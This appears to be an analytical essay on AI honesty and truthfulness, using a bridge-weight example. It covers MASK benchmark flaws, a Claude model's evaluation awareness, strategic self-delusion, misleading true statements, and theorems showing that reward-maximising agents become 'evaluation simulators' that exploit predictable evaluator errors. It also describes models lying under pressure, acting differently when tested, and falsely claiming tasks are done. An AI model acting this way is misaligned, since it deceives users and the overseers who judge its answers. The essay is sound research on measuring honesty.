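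This choice may also distort comparisons between models. The prompts push towards falsehoods, so a model that already believes the falsehood, as Model C did, is under no pressure to lie. Smaller models have more false beliefs, so the prompts may pressure them to lie less often, which could account for some of the negative correlation with scale. Leaving out examples where the model has no belief does not correct for this. Researchers could compare models only on propositions about which they all have correct beliefs, or first find out what each model believes and then pressure it to say the opposite. The second method would not need an answer key, so it could also cover disputed questions. On those, however, it would be harder to tell whether the pressure had made the model lie or changed its belief.

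For some examples, the honesty score itself depends on facts that the benchmark's designers supplied. When the prompt contains the facts, testers assume that the model believes them instead of asking it, and they count a conflicting statement as a lie. *Replicating the MASK benchmark* reports 274 such examples among the 1,000 public ones. The assumption is usually reasonable, since a model that has just read that a product failed its safety test probably believes it. But if a model distrusted the prompt and said so, testers would count its statement as a lie even though it matched the model's belief.

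The accuracy score depends on ground-truth labels, most of which came from language models. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether each proposition was true, and a person searched Google when the two disagreed. Both were also among the models tested. If they made the same mistake and nobody caught it in the final review, the benchmark would count the mistaken belief as accurate and give a lower score to any model with the correct one.

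The judge can also misread what an answer says. When the researchers judged 150 examples by hand, their final results agreed with the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time. For numbers, somebody has to decide how far a statement can differ from a belief before it counts as a lie. *MASK*, the documentation for a version of the test in a UK AI Security Institute collection, lists this tolerance as a setting that users can change. A model that believes the bridge's limit is 8 tonnes and says 8.5 could count as honest under one setting and lying under another. A theory of truth would not resolve these difficulties, because they are about content.

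### Whether neutral answers reveal belief

MASK's honesty score depends on the assumption that a model says what it believes when it is not under pressure. Ren and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for this. First, larger models more often give consistent answers to neutral prompts, as one would expect if they had firmer beliefs. Second, after GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers asked it whether its answer was true, using a question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases that the benchmark had classed as either lying or honest.

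But the follow-up is also a neutral question, so it would not expose a model that lies in neutral settings too. Suppose a developer has trained a model to tell everyone that the bridge is safe, but the model keeps its own lorries off it. The model answers "yes" three times, then "yes" again under pressure. MASK would record it as honest and inaccurate, like model C. To tell the two models apart, a tester needs evidence from the model's activations or from its decisions, which Smolin and Wilder used to work out a degree of belief.

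The consistency check also works poorly for uncertain beliefs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the bridge can carry the lorry, and each time independently answers "yes" with that probability. The chance that its three answers agree is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so testers would usually record no belief, and the benchmark would then not count anything the model said under pressure as a lie. With a credence of 0.9, the chance of agreement is 0.73. Even when the answers of the model with 0.6 credence did agree, they might all be "no", and testers would record the opposite of what it thought more likely.

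The belief and the statement also come from different conversations, so if the pressure prompt changed the model's belief, a sincere answer would look like a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence or present a well-researched argument. They also tried to set examples in years that the models' training data covered, so that a model would have no good reason to infer that the facts had changed.

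Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). MASK would be a better guide to the ordinary behaviour of a model that followed this clause, though such a model could still lie both in tests and in ordinary use.

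Anthropic's findings suggest that the clause is hard to satisfy. In a separate audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, investigators examined the model's internal states for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction of the change matters for MASK, because a model that is honest only because it suspects a test will score too high, while one that treats the pressure prompt as a harmless exercise may score too low.

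### Belief, facts and uncertainty in a developer's standards

Developers have not always distinguished honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information", which is a standard of truthfulness. By 2026 the company was measuring several things under the heading of honesty, and its definitions use different standards:

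| What Anthropic measures | What counts against the model | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | belief |
| User deception | deceiving a user intentionally and without prompting | intention |
| False completion claims | saying a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not | facts |
| Important omissions | leaving out facts the user would clearly find important | the user's needs |
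| Closed-book factual questions | answering wrongly instead of abstaining | facts and uncertainty |

The definition of a false completion claim applies truthfulness only to whether an agent has finished a task, so it also covers honest mistakes about that. Neither honesty nor truthfulness covers important omissions, since an agent can leave out a failed test without asserting anything false.

In the closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without looking anything up. It gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. If the model is well calibrated and has credence c in its best answer, answering earns c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 points on average, so it should answer when c is above 0.5. The model loses a point for sincerely stating a false belief, which MASK would not penalize. The scoring rewards the model for knowing roughly how reliable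 its beliefs are, but not for telling the user. A model with a credence of 0.6 gains on average by answering, and scores no better for adding that it is unsure.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the factual questions, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its overall score was about the same. It falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic's audit found it somewhat more honest overall, but it did worse on MASK. A business using it as an agent might reasonably care more about the improvement in its task reports, while someone who reads its answers through another company's app has more reason to worry about the MASK result.

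## What belief-based honesty permits: careless falsehood, convenient belief and misleading truth

Step 5 of the proposal says that belief-based honesty is what we want from AI systems. But a system can say only what it believes and still form its beliefs carelessly, believe whatever is useful to say, or mislead people. Anthropic has separate measures for omissions and false completion claims, which suggests that the company doesn't think it is enough for a model's statements to match its beliefs.

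### Careless falsehood

Suppose the system that advises the lorry driver has read an old survey that gives the bridge's limit as 12 tonnes. The council has since cut the limit to 8 tonnes and put a notice on its website. The system could have found the notice in seconds but never looked for it. It tells the driver that the bridge can carry the lorry, and because it believes this, it is honest.

Evans and colleagues call this a negligent falsehood, whatever the system's reasons for making the statement, and they propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods rather than falsehoods in general. One reason is that the people checking a system's statements don't always know which ones are false. They can only look for statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and how likely is unacceptable depends on the context. A statement that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true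 can still fail if the system makes it with far more confidence than it deserves. The other reason is that this standard is fairer to the system, because a mistake is not negligent if everything pointed to a limit of 12 tonnes or if no AI system of the time could have spotted the problem.

This standard differs from the original definition of truthfulness. A system that checks every available source and finds 12 tonnes in all of them is not negligent, though its driver is in just as much danger. A confident guess that turns out to be correct may still fail the standard, because it was unacceptably likely to be false when the system made it. In practice, Evans and colleagues ask for something close to good evidence, including evidence that the system could have used but didn't. The standard mentions falsehood, but a deflationist can easily restate it by asking how likely it is that the bridge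 can't carry the lorry. Somebody still has to estimate this, and the honesty rule was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

A system can also be careless in how it speaks. *The Polite Liar* applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A system that bluffs breaks the honesty rule. But suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence in each answer, and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its record. If it still words every answer as "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time without any warning. Whether the model has broken the honesty rule depends on whether 70 per cent confidence counts as belief, which the rule doesn't specify.

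### Convenient belief

A system under pressure to say something false can satisfy the honesty rule by coming to believe it. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. To see how training might cause it, suppose a chatbot gains 1 point when a driver likes its answer and loses 2 points when its answer conflicts with its belief. Drivers like to hear "yes" when they ask whether the bridge will hold, but it is too weak.

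| The chatbot believes the bridge is | It answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| too weak | "No, it can't" | 0 |
| too weak | "Yes, it can" | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| strong enough | "Yes, it can" | 1 |

Without the penalty for dishonesty, the chatbot would earn 1 point by lying and would gain nothing more by deceiving itself. With the penalty, it can earn the point only by holding the false belief. If the trainer also took away 2 points for a false answer, the bottom row would fall to −1 and the correct answer would score best, but the trainer would have to know the truth about the bridge to do this.

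Evans and colleagues also worry that a developer could cause such delusions deliberately, choosing ones that mislead users as much as possible while causing the system few problems. Developers can do this at least with plausible falsehoods, some of which Slocum and colleagues implanted by training a model on artificial documents. A system might even change its own beliefs to fit each falsehood it was about to state. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are unsure whether an AI system could do this directly, but find it plausible that one could influence its beliefs in other ways.

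They illustrate the problem with a detective called Cooper, who wants to learn the secrets of a flat-earth society. The society tests new members with a very accurate lie detector, and Cooper lies badly, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for a while that the earth is flat. At the meeting he sincerely says that the earth is obviously flat, passes the test and hears the secrets, which he still knows after the pill wears off.

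At the meeting, Cooper says only what he believes, so a better lie detector would not catch him. A test that only compares an AI system's statement with its belief at that moment would miss the same behavior in the system. A tester would have to find out how the system formed that belief.

Something similar can happen without self-deception. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other employees know is false. In an AI system with several agents, one agent might read the bridge's sensors and send only reassuring summaries to another agent that talks to drivers. If the summaries contain only true statements, no agent has to say anything it disbelieves, even though the system as a whole has the information that would correct what drivers are told. A truthfulness standard would let a regulator hold the company responsible for the system's output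 without first deciding which agent's belief counts.

### Misleading truth

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published a study of what people mean by the word "lie". In one of their stories, John, who has recently started dating Mary, asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

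Mary believes what she says and it is true, so she satisfies both the honesty and truthfulness rules. An AI system could also satisfy both by telling the driver, "A 10-tonne lorry crossed this morning," when it knows that the lorry was over the limit and lucky to get across.

Truthfulness is therefore no improvement on honesty here. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they think this is too vague to enforce as a standard. Instead, they suggest asking a truthful system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement to be misleading. If the driver asks this about the morning's lorry, a truthful system can't say no. It could refuse to answer, but that would be a warning. An honest system would also have to admit that it had misled the driver, unless it had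 a convenient belief about that too. The method works only if somebody asks the question, though a developer could have a second program ask it.

A longer deception can consist entirely of true statements that aren't individually misleading. Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, reports an example from the philosopher Nicholas Laskowski in which criminals use a truthful chatbot to win a victim's trust before defrauding them.

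### Honesty as giving reasons for trust

Laskowski concludes that it may be more useful to make chatbots trustworthy than just truthful. He and Nathan Howard have developed an account of honesty based on games, which the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarises as following the rules that others trust you to follow. Every cooperative activity has norms, and participants are entitled to trust each other to follow them. According to Howard and Laskowski, someone acts honestly towards another person by following these norms and so vindicating that trust, and acts dishonestly by culpably breaking the norms and so violating it.

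This explains why some false statements are not dishonest. Stairs describes Fran, who has a terrible migraine but says "Fine" when a casual acquaintance in a grocery store asks how she is. By custom, the usual norm of assertion does not apply to such polite exchanges, so she violates nobody's trust.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues build on this account but remove the references to entitlement and culpability. Suppose a businessman called Connor points out that a draft contract gives him 17 per cent of his partner's profits, when they had agreed on 16. This is unusually honest of him, even though his partner wasn't entitled to expect it. And somebody who lies to a murderer about where the victim is hiding acts dishonestly, even though nobody should blame them. Their own definition covers both cases. An act is honest to the extent that it gives someone objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate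 in their shared activity, and dishonest to the extent that it gives objective reasons for distrust. A reason is objective if a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would take it into account. John may trust Mary more after her answer about Valentino, but an adviser who knew about the date would tell him not to.

They think honesty in conversation amounts to following the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. People exchanging information should be relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. They should also try to say what is true, which means not saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Belief-based honesty covers only a small part of these requirements.

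| | Belief-based honesty | Truthfulness | Trust-based honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless falsehood | permits it | forbids it | counts it as dishonest |
| Convenient false belief | permits stating it | forbids stating it | counts the whole strategy as dishonest |
| Misleading truth | permits it | permits it | counts it as dishonest |

A careless falsehood breaks Grice's rule about evidence. It may also break a rule that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add, called Consideration, which forbids saying something if you have reason to think that the listener, given their stakes, would not rely on evidence like yours. In their example, Norma reads a weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. She can say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk. But if Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should tell him that she might be wrong.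 Consideration also applies to the driver for whom crossing was worth 10 and falling into the river −100. This driver should cross only if the bridge has more than a 100/110 chance of holding, or about 91 per cent. A system with a credence of 0.9 should therefore not give this driver a flat "yes", even if 0.9 is enough for it to count as believing that the bridge will hold.

Consideration also covers speakers who know their beliefs may be biased. Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, so when he plays her his music she notices only its strengths and sincerely concludes that it is great. She knows she tends to do this, and that she often can't tell when it is happening. If Jeremy is deciding whether to send the music to a producer, it would not be fully honest of her to say only that it is great. For an AI system that tends to agree with its users, this standard is more demanding than saying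 what it believes, and probably more useful.

Their treatment of strategic delusion is less complete. They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that one action can have several descriptions. Somebody working a pump may be moving a handle, filling a cistern and poisoning a household. Cooper's statement at the meeting is honest on its own, but it is also a step in deceiving the society, which is dishonest. An agent that always acted honestly would never have taken the pill. This argument works because Cooper planned the deception before he changed his beliefs. The chatbot in the points example planned nothing, because training gave it the false belief. It therefore had no larger dishonest act to refuse, although a developer who had deliberately trained it this way would have acted dishonestly. Consideration might still help if the chatbot had reason to suspect that its training had biased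 it, as Suze does.

Mary's answer is dishonest because she tells John less than the conversation requires. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say the same of St Athanasius. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that honesty comes in degrees, so he was less dishonest than if he had lied.

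The trust-based account can also be more lenient than the honesty rule. A creationist teacher who tells a class that humans evolved breaks the honesty rule, because the teacher doesn't believe it. The trust-based account doesn't count this as dishonest, because students trust a teacher to teach what the scientific evidence supports, not personal convictions. Similarly, a council might want its chatbot to give the official weight limit even if the chatbot has formed a different view. A developer who used this account would have to specify the system's role in much more detail. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that people now use the same system as a friend, a lawyer and a therapist, sometimes in one conversation.

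The trust-based account does bring truth back, because speakers must try to say what is true, and what counts as an objective reason for trust depends on facts that the listener may not know. But neither requirement depends on the nature of truth. Trying to say what is true about the bridge means trying not to say that it can carry the lorry unless it can, and being fully informed about Mary means knowing, among other things, about the date.

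The account doesn't require speakers to succeed, either. In another example, a Greek general called Orelia tells her king that they will win a battle, because an oracle told her so. Both believe in the oracle, so she is honest even if the oracle is unreliable. This fits awkwardly with the definition, since a fully informed adviser would tell the king not to rely on Orelia's predictions. The adviser could still tell him to trust her to cooperate as well as she can, but the king needs more than that to plan a battle.

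### Whether honesty applies to tools

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but if it fails to go off they feel annoyed rather than betrayed. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his regular habits, but he would not have wronged them by sleeping in. On this view, to trust or distrust someone is to treat them as a person. Since honesty is about reasons for trust, it applies only to systems we can appropriately treat as persons.

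Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object to the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, which requires a predictor to be honest without being an agent. They think that only persons can be honest or dishonest, and that only agents can be persons, so the predictor could be neither honest nor dishonest. They recommend that Bengio and colleagues call the predictor reliable instead, as we would a calculator. Anthropic can consistently ask its model Claude to be honest, because it treats Claude as something like a person, whether or not it is right to.

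This objection seems to be mainly about words. Bengio and colleagues define the property they need without mentioning trust, and their argument would be no weaker if they called it reliability. The restriction matters more to a developer who adopts the trust-based definition, because it makes a disputed question about personhood part of the definition of honesty. The belief-based definition avoids that question, though a developer who uses it must still decide whether the system has beliefs. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold a rival view, that artefacts can be trustworthy by fulfilling obligations that come from their functions. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced by it, but accept that if it were right, their concept of honesty could also apply to tools.

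### Whether honesty itself aims at truth

The accounts so far treat an honest mistake as fully honest. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, argues that it falls short of the ideal:

1. An act of communication is honest only if the speaker intends to express the truth.
2. If it is part of being a certain kind of thing to have a certain aim, then the ideal things of that kind achieve the aim.
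3. So ideal honest acts express the truth.

Dougherty supports the second step by comparing honesty with belief. Belief aims at truth, and the best beliefs are true. In the same way, a speaker who sincerely states a false belief is honest, but not ideally honest. They may still have been completely honest, meaning as honest as they could be at the time. Similarly, someone who stays out of a shop to avoid buying unhealthy food can be completely self-controlled in this sense, but someone with ideal self-control could go in and resist.

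Dougherty argues that the aim of expressing one's beliefs and the aim of saying something true are inseparable, in reply to the natural objection that honest speakers have only the first aim. Someone who says "I believe that Frida is innocent" may be reporting only a belief, but they still intend to say something true about what they believe.

The second step is more doubtful. The aim of a search is to find something, but the police can search an empty house perfectly and find nobody. We could say either that an ideal search must succeed or that this search was ideal and the house was empty. Likewise, when every available record gives the wrong limit, we could say that the system's honesty was perfect and its information was bad. Dougherty's best reason for including truth is that we care about honesty largely because it lets us learn about the world from other people, not just about what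 they think. This is a good reason to want accurate speakers, but it doesn't show that accuracy is part of honesty.

The argument gives mixed results for the hard cases. Dougherty counts indirect messages as part of what a speaker expresses, so Mary is dishonest because she intends John to infer something she believes is false. The driver's system with the old survey and Cooper at his meeting are honest, but not ideally honest. The same is true of a system that checked every source but was unlucky, so failing to express the truth doesn't by itself distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Dougherty does suggest that ideal honesty also requires seeking the truth, which would distinguish them.

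A deflationary account of truth is enough for this view. Dougherty says that honest speakers don't have to think about truth and need only intend to say what is the case. For example, to say honestly that Girish was playing the trumpet at 10pm, a speaker must intend to say so only if he was.

### Sincerity and Accuracy

Instead of building truth into honesty, a developer could ask for a second virtue alongside it. Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, discusses what he calls the virtues of truth, which people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others. The two main ones are Sincerity, which is roughly saying what you believe, and Accuracy, which is taking the trouble to get your beliefs right. (Accuracy with a capital letter is a disposition, whereas a system's beliefs can be accurate by luck.)

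Williams explains why people need both by imagining a simple society whose members depend on each other for information. Someone up a tree can see a danger that those on the ground can't. The others need the lookout to look carefully and to report honestly. A lookout who looks carelessly and then sincerely reports what they think they saw is almost as bad as one who lies.

The system that never checked the council's website lacks Accuracy, and so does one that believes whatever pleases drivers. Williams thinks that Accuracy includes resisting wishful thinking and self-deception, so it is the virtue that strategic delusion damages. As for misleading truths, he treats Sincerity as trustworthiness in speech, and criticises people who "fetishize" assertion by supposing that they can freely mislead others as long as they don't lie.

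This describes the first two cases more naturally than calling them dishonest does. If a developer finds that a system's answers are wrong, it helps to know whether the system needs to investigate more carefully or to stop hiding what it found.

Williams does not define truth, and Metapsychology's review of *Truth and Truthfulness* notes that he warns readers not to expect a definition. He also says that truth, as a property of propositions, isn't strictly the kind of thing that can have value. By "the value of truth" he means the value of activities such as finding out and telling. A deflationist can accept all this, since making an effort to have true beliefs about bridges means trying not to believe that a bridge is safe unless it is safe.

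But Williams objects to the view that true beliefs are worth having only because they are useful. Horwich explained why people want true beliefs mostly by their usefulness, and strategic delusion shows a limit of that explanation. The driver wants a true belief about the bridge because the driver will be on it. A chatbot scored by ratings loses nothing if the bridge collapses, so it has no practical reason of its own to correct a false belief that drivers like. A developer can't assume that a system will learn to aim for accuracy because accuracy is useful, and may have to train for it separately. This point is about what to value, and it doesn't require truth to have an underlying nature.

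Williams also asks what a passion for truthfulness could be a passion for if there were no truth. The question is awkward for anyone who demands honesty from AI because they doubt that any claim about the world is really true, but not for a developer who accepts that bridges really have weight limits and only wants to avoid defining truth.

### Disagreement between honest systems

Sincerity and good evidence may still not be enough. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), Huw Price distinguishes three norms that a speaker can break:

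- Sincerity: it is incorrect to assert that p if you do not believe that p.
- Warrant: it is incorrect to assert that p if you do not have adequate grounds for believing that p.
- Truth: it is incorrect to assert that p if it is not the case that p.

Price imagines a community whose members recognise only the norms of sincerity and warrant. They criticise each other for lying and for poor reasoning, but when two of them sincerely say opposite things, each on adequate grounds, neither thinks the other has done anything incorrect. They treat the difference much as we treat two diners ordering different dishes. Price thinks that under the norm of truth, if you and I disagree, one of us must be wrong even if we have both been careful. That gives us a reason to argue until we find out who is wrong, which is the "friction" of his title.

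Suppose one agent read a survey that gives the limit as 12 tonnes, and another read an equally reputable survey that gives it as 8. Each reports its belief honestly and on good evidence. If their developer trained them only to be sincere and to have adequate grounds, those rules don't imply that one of the reports must be mistaken.

It seems that the agents could learn from each other without a third norm if they treat other speakers' reports as evidence about the bridge. When the first agent hears "8 tonnes", it has new evidence, and a good norm of warrant would require it to reconsider. But the agent also needs a motive to look for more evidence when its present grounds are adequate. If only the driver suffers from a mistake, the agent may have no such motive unless the norm of truth provides it.

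Philosophers disagree about whether Price's third norm is necessary. According to Knowles (2026), Richard Rorty accepted that truth can't be reduced to justification or usefulness, but denied that it is a norm or goal of inquiry. Rorty thought that people who already try to justify their beliefs do nothing different when they also try to make them true. Price's imagined community is meant to show that they do.

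The norm doesn't contain the word "true", so a deflationist can state it as easily as the other two. Price, like Wright, disagrees with deflationists about whether they can explain why the norm matters. He thinks that when people call an assertion true or false they express approval or disapproval of it, and that this role in conversation is as important as helping people generalise. Shapiro (2024), in *Truth's dialectical role*, agrees that deflationists have neglected what the word does in conversation, but thinks speakers use it to accept or reject someone's authority on a matter. On Shapiro's account, people can make factual claims to each other without holding that a false assertion is incorrect just because it is false. Even if Shapiro is right, a developer whose users will drive across the bridge has good reason to train the agents to treat a false answer as a mistake.

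## Truthfulness and the question of who judges what is true

A developer who wants to train a system to treat false answers as mistakes has to find out which answers are false. Deflationism provides no method for doing this, so someone or something still has to check the answers against the facts. In training, the evaluator checks them. The evaluator is the person or mechanism that judges the system's answers.

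A developer who aims for honesty instead may still need an evaluator of the facts, because developers usually can't read a system's beliefs well enough to reward it for stating them. They can reward true answers and hope that the system becomes honest as a result. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues work out mathematically when this succeeds, focusing on questions about things that the system may know but its developers cannot observe, such as hidden damage to a bridge. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem informally in 2021.

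### The world's model and the agent's model

Friedl and colleagues represent a situation as a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. For the bridge, the variables might be the condition of the steel, the weight limit, the sign and the agent's answer. The steel's condition influences the limit, which influences the sign. An arrow from the sign to the answer means that the agent sees the sign before it answers.

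They use two models of this kind. The world's model shows how the variables really depend on each other and how probable their values are. The agent's model shows what the agent believes about the same variables. Suppose the driver asks about the weight limit, Y, and the agent answers y.

- The answer is truthful if Y = y.
- The answer is honest if the agent's model makes no other value more probable than y.

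If o is what the agent has observed, and Pr is probability according to the agent's model, then the condition for honesty is:

*Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′*

Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness without using the word "true". They use the variable Y to generalise over questions, as English speakers do with the word "true", and their definition does not assume any particular account of what truth is.

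### When an honest answer is probably false

Under this definition, a system can be honest while giving an answer that is probably false by its own credences. Suppose it has a credence of 0.4 that the limit is 8 tonnes, 0.35 that it is 10 and 0.25 that it is 12. If the driver asks what the limit is, the honest answer is "8 tonnes", although the system assigns a 60 per cent chance to this being wrong. Most people would not say that the system believes the limit is 8 tonnes, so this standard differs from asserting only what one believes.

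It can also make honest answers contradict each other. If the driver asks whether the bridge can carry a 10-tonne lorry, the honest answer is yes, because the credences for 10 and 12 tonnes add up to 0.6. The system could then honestly tell the driver both that the limit is 8 tonnes and that a 10-tonne lorry can cross, since each answer is its best guess about a separate question.

Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they have chosen one of several ways to understand the driver's question. The definition of honesty would have to change to fit the other readings.

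| What the driver might be asking | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| What is your best guess? | 8 tonnes |
| Is there a limit that you believe is the right one? | no |
| How likely do you think each limit is? | 40% for 8 tonnes, 35% for 10, 25% for 12 |
| What limit do you expect on average? | 9.7 tonnes |

The average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 9.7, which is not one of the limits the system assigns a probability to. Friedl and colleagues chose the best guess because it is conceptually clearer and because language models mostly answer in plain statements.

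A developer could reward the system for reporting its credences instead. Statisticians have designed scoring rules, such as one based on squared error, that give forecasters the best average score when they report their actual credences. But somebody has to tell the scorer what the limit turned out to be, so these rules also need an evaluator. They also give the system a reason to be honest only while someone is scoring it, whereas Friedl and colleagues want a system that stays honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

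### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest mistakes with a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside. The referee relies on linesmen whose reports are 99 per cent accurate. When they wrongly report an offside and the referee believes them, the decision is honest but not truthful, and nobody with the same information could have done better.

Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but thinks they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee ignores them and rules it offside. This is also an honest mistake, but this referee had all the information needed to avoid it. The mistake came from a false belief about how the linesmen arrive at their reports.

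An agent with enough information and an accurate enough model of the world would make neither kind of mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that its honest answers would be exactly the truthful ones. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that what the agent observes settles the question, so that the world's model gives the right answer a probability of 1.
2. Let δ be a limit on how much expected reward the agent loses, in any situation, compared with the best possible behaviour. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had shown that an agent with a small δ must have a nearly accurate model of the world. The errors in its probabilities are at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the situation.
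3. The agent therefore gives the right answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ.
4. When Cδ is below 0.5, the right answer is the agent's best guess, so the honest answer is true.

If C were 10, for example, the agent would have to lose less than 0.05 in every situation, including unfamiliar ones.

The theorem depends on several other assumptions:

- The agent's model has the same variables as the world's model, which sets aside the problem of translating a system's unfamiliar concepts.
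- Each question clearly refers to one of these variables.
- The agent is never wrong about what it observes. It may not know that a sign is out of date, but it reads the sign correctly.
- The best way to behave depends on what the world is like.
- The agent's answer does not change the facts that determine its reward. The theorem does not cover an adviser whose "yes" sends so many lorries across that the bridge weakens.

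Even then, it holds for almost all situations of this kind rather than all of them.

The most restrictive assumption in practice is probably that the agent's observations settle the question. Calls by linesmen who are 99 per cent accurate do not meet it, and neither does the published evidence on minimum wages if it leaves open whether they reduce employment. In such cases, even a perfect reasoner's best guess could be false, so the theorem is least useful for the disputed questions that made honesty attractive.

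Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty when the agent lacks information. Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. A referee who trusts the linesmen expects to earn the most by following them, and so says what seems most likely to be true, even though it is sometimes false. Similarly, if a correct answer about the weight limit earns 1 point, the system with credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 expects 0.4 points for saying "8 tonnes" and less for anything else.

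### Learning what the evaluator believes

Real evaluators can be wrong, so Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the model as another variable. The evaluator has its own limited observations and rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. The reward then depends on what the evaluator thinks about the bridge, and only indirectly on the bridge itself.

Suppose the evaluator is an inspector who judges bridges mainly by their paint, while the agent also has readings from sensors in the steel. One bridge has fresh paint and cracked steel. The agent is 90 per cent sure that the bridge is too weak, but 95 per cent sure that the inspector will pass it. If the agent earns 1 point for matching the inspector's verdict and 0 otherwise, it expects 0.05 points for saying "too weak" and 0.95 for saying "strong enough", so it does best by giving the answer it thinks is probably false.

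Not every kind of mistake has this effect. Suppose instead that the inspector judges steel correctly but records the wrong verdict for one bridge in ten, at random. The agent then expects the inspector to record "too weak" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer still earns the most. The mistakes about paint are harmful because the agent can predict them. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely fact.

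It has been proved that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that maximizes its reward is dishonest. Such an agent is called an evaluation simulator because it answers by predicting the evaluator's judgement. It tells the truth whenever it expects the evaluator to get the answer right, so it may look honest on nearly every question that anybody checks.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a system trained on an answer key that wrongly gives the bridge's limit as 12 tonnes would learn to lie rather than believe the key, because the system is capable enough to have an accurate model of the bridge. A weaker system might sincerely believe the wrong limit.

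A careful developer might respond by training the system only on questions that the evaluator always gets right. Friedl and colleagues show that this is not enough either. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, and every label used in training is right. After training, the system has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Two systems could have done equally well in training:

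| | System that reports whether the code works | System that predicts the engineer's label |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code in training | "faulty" | "faulty" |
| Code with a fault the engineer would miss | "faulty" | "correct" |

The training results give the developer no reason to prefer one system to the other. Friedl and colleagues prove in general that if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally successful agents may produce the evaluation simulator. So no method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They say the same results apply to systems that only answer questions, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI".

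The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. A training method might usually produce a system that reports whether the code works, perhaps because that is easier to learn than predicting the engineer's judgement. Researchers would have to test this by experiment. They could also choose between the two systems by examining their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods of this kind to provide feedback. But probes that detect truth or belief from a model's activations usually learn from statements that people have labelled. If the labels are right only where the labeller is competent, a probe could likewise learn to detect what the labeller would think.

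### What judges decide and what systems learn

Two claims about judges are easy to confuse:

- A statement is true if and only if the judge says it is true.
- A system trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to say what the judge says is true.

A deflationist has to reject the claim that the judge's verdict makes a statement true, because a judge can be wrong about a bridge's weight limit, just as a whole town can. In Friedl and colleagues' model, the evaluator and the weight limit are also separate variables, and the evaluator can be mistaken only because the two can differ.

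The claim that training rewards the answers an inspector marks as right is compatible with any theory of truth, including deflationism. A developer who holds a correspondence theory, on which truth is a matter of fitting the facts, will still reward those answers.

In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that developers treat "ground truth" as a set of simply observed facts, when people have in fact decided how to frame the problem, which data to collect and what counts as a good answer. They examined InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had 40 English-speaking workers choose the best of several answers to each prompt. OpenAI reported considerable disagreement among the workers.

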